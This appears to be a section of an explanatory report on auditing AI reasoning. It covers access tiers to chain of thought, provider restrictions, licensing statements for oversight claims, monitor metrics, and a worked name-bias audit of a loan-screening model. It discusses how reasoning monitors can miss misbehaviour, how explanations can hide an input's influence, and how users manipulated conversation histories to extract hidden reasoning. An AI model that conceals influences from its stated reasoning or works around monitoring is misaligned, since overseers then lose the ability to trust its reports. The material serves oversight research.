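Null results need careful wording too. If a test with 100 runs per condition and a 14-point margin of error finds no difference, it supports the conclusion "we found no effect larger than 14 points", but not "the reasoning is post-hoc".

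### What each level of access allows

Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access: the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning, a processed version of that reasoning such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to users. These tiers describe what an evaluator can read, but several tests in the table also require the evaluator to change the model's reasoning and have the model continue from the changed version.

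An evaluator with the model's weights can attempt the tests in every row. One who can read and edit the raw reasoning can attempt all but the last. One who sees only a summary or a final explanation can attempt the first two, and also the sixth if the provider lets users turn reasoning off. A summary also makes the second test's results harder to interpret, because if a cue is missing, the model may have left it out of its reasoning or the summariser may have dropped it. Li and colleagues note that summarising can also remove hesitation and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

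The major providers now offer very little access to raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI gives similar information in its guide to reasoning models, as does Google's *Gemini thinking* for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. Open-weight models are the exception, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full text for the company's own. In the second half of 2026, the position was:

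| Provider | Reasoning a user can read | Can a user supply edited reasoning? | Can a user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary by another model, or nothing | No | Not on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI (hosted models) | An optional summary | No | Not on GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | An optional summary | The guide describes no way to | On 2.5 Flash, but not on 3.1 Pro |
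| Open-weight models, such as gpt-oss | All of it | Yes | Usually, by making the model answer at once |

All three companies return the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which a user can send back so that the model can continue from it. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards also reject replies that the user has begun for them, so an evaluator cannot use that method to make them continue from edited text either. An evaluator can still paste altered reasoning into an ordinary message, but the model may then treat it as the user's opinion, as Han and colleagues found.

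Users who couldn't read or edit a model's encrypted reasoning could once test it indirectly by changing the messages before it, which would pair the reasoning with a prompt it wasn't written for. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its API now returns an error in such cases unless the user agrees to drop the reasoning. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Opus 5.5 it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced it because people were using such edits to extract Claude's reasoning and train other models on it.

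From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's API likewise drops reasoning if the user edits or inserts anything before it, but not if the user only deletes a whole earlier item. An auditor might therefore put a cue in a separate message, let the model reason as far as a tool call, then delete the message and let the model finish. That would show whether reasoning written with the cue still affects the answer after the cue is deleted, although the auditor couldn't read the reasoning.

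For the most part, an outside auditor of a closed model can test claims about the prompt and about disclosure, but needs the provider's help to test claims about the reasoning itself. The auditor could test an open-weight model instead, but the results would apply only to that model.

### Marking each link in the argument

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should publish a short "licensing statement" with it. The statement defines the property claimed and its scope, names the access tier and the text or activations examined, and lists the links between the evidence and the conclusion. These links run from the model to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the output, and from both to the monitor, the person or program checking the model.

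A link is "supported" if a test backs it, "unsupported" if a test failed to back it, and "assumed" if nobody has tested it. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported and not licensed if any of them is unsupported. If none is unsupported but at least one is assumed, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should include a way to test the assumption.

Their example is a university that uses the results of their professor-cue study to audit a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. The results support the link from the reasoning and answers to the monitor, so the university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested. The results don't support the link from the model to its reasoning, so the university shouldn't show students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. Nobody tested whether the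 answers depended on the reasoning, so the university may only conditionally treat the answers as based on the reasoning.

This format makes it hard to hide a missing step, but Li and colleagues label a link "unsupported" even when a test was merely inconclusive. An evaluator who runs a small, inconclusive test therefore gets a worse verdict than one who runs no test, which rewards leaving links untested. Separate labels for "tested, inconclusive" and "tested, contradicted" would fix this. The current labels also leave out effect size, so a link can count as supported when the effect is real but too small to matter.

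### Useful monitoring without a causal explanation

People who monitor models for misbehaviour may object that they don't need to know what caused an answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour, but still think it is worth doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

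The objection is correct but incomplete. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Reasoning can help with this even if it had no effect on the answer, as long as it differs between good and bad runs.

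The usual measures reflect this. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for one called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, so that g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If 200 of 10,000 runs are bad, the monitor flags 160 of them along with 490 good runs. About one in four flagged runs is bad, compared with one in 50 overall, so human reviewers can find bad runs faster by starting with the flagged ones. The 9,350 unflagged runs include 40 bad ones, or 0.4%. None of these figures depends on whether the reasoning caused the behaviour.

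Monitoring tests support a claim about how often a particular monitor catches a particular behaviour in the setting tested. To claim that reading the reasoning helped, the evaluator also has to compare the monitor with one that reads only actions and answers, because in Li and colleagues' cue study a rule that used only the answer did as well as the monitor.

A good monitoring score doesn't justify telling a rejected applicant that the stated reasons produced the decision, and it doesn't show that the monitor will work on the next model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Causal evidence can also go out of date, but it can give a reason to expect monitoring to keep working. For example, if a model can't do a harmful task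 without writing out the steps, signs of the task are likely to appear in the text as long as that remains true.

### An audit of a model that screens applications

Suppose a lender uses a closed model to screen loan applications. The model returns a decision followed by a short explanation, and an auditor can see nothing else. The auditor submits 400 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, using the same version of the model throughout and submitting them in random order. The results are:

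| | Second name: reject | Second name: accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name: reject | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| First name: accept | 44 | 236 | 280 |
| Total | 144 | 256 | 400 |

The model rejects 30% of applications under the first name and 36% under the second. McNemar's test asks whether this difference could be due to chance, using only the 64 pairs in which the decisions differ:

(44 − 20)² / (44 + 20) = 9.0, p ≈ 0.003

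If the name had no effect, random variation between runs would rarely split those 64 pairs as unevenly as 44 to 20. The auditor can therefore report that changing the name raised the rejection rate on these applications by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10. This conclusion is causal, and the auditor reached it without access to the model's reasoning or activations.

The result applies only to these two names. The second name may suggest a different ethnic group, but it may also be rarer or longer. To claim that the model disadvantages a group, the auditor would need to repeat the test with many names from each group and check that the effect depends on the group. Swapping names within a group would show how much a change of name affects the output when the group stays the same.

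**What the explanations disclose.** No explanation mentions the name. The two explanations in a pair are probably similar, so it is safer to count each pair once. The 95% upper bound on the share of pairs with a mention is then

1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

The same calculation gives 6.6% for the 44 pairs in which the model rejected only the second name. This figure is more relevant to hidden influence but much less precise. The auditor can say that the explanations rarely if ever mention the name, and that reading them would not have revealed the name's effect. The auditor would also have to check for indirect references, such as a remark about the applicant's "background", before claiming that the explanations don't disclose the effect in any form.

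**A particular applicant.** These results don't establish that the name led to rejection for 44 particular applicants, because at least two situations would produce them. In one, the model always gives the same decision on the same text, so the second name led to rejection for 44 applicants and the first name did so for 20. In the other, the model's decisions vary from run to run. About 124 applicants are borderline, each with a 40% chance of rejection under the first name and 59% under the second, and the name makes no difference to the rest. On average, this also gives 44 applicants rejected only under the second name and 20 rejected only under the first. In this situation, though, the second name put all 124 at a disadvantage, including some whom the model accepted both times.

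The auditor could tell these situations apart by submitting all 400 applications under the first name again. No decisions would change in the first situation, while about 60 would change in the second.

A claim about one borderline applicant would need many runs of that application under each name. With 100 runs each, the auditor would usually detect a difference of 19 percentage points. The auditor could then say that the second name raises this applicant's chance of rejection, but not whether it caused the rejection the applicant actually received. The rejection rates imply that the name made the difference in at least 32% of this applicant's rejections under the second name, (0.59 − 0.40) / 0.59, but the auditor can't tell from them which rejections those were.

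**A particular reasoning step.** Suppose an explanation attributes a rejection to a short employment history. The auditor could lengthen the history in the application and see whether the model then accepts it. This would test whether the employment history affects the decision, but not whether a written step about it does. The explanation can't affect the decision because it is written afterwards. If the model also reasons privately before deciding, the auditor would need the provider's help to edit a step in that reasoning and compare the results with resampling.

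The name could lead the model to write harsher reasoning, or it could affect the decision directly. Either route could produce the same figures of 44 and 20. To separate them, the provider could also pair each version of the application with the reasoning written for the other, and record the rejection rate for all four combinations of name and reasoning. To claim where in the model the effect arises, the provider would also need to patch activations from the second-name run into the first-name run, using as a control another name that leaves the rejection rate unchanged.
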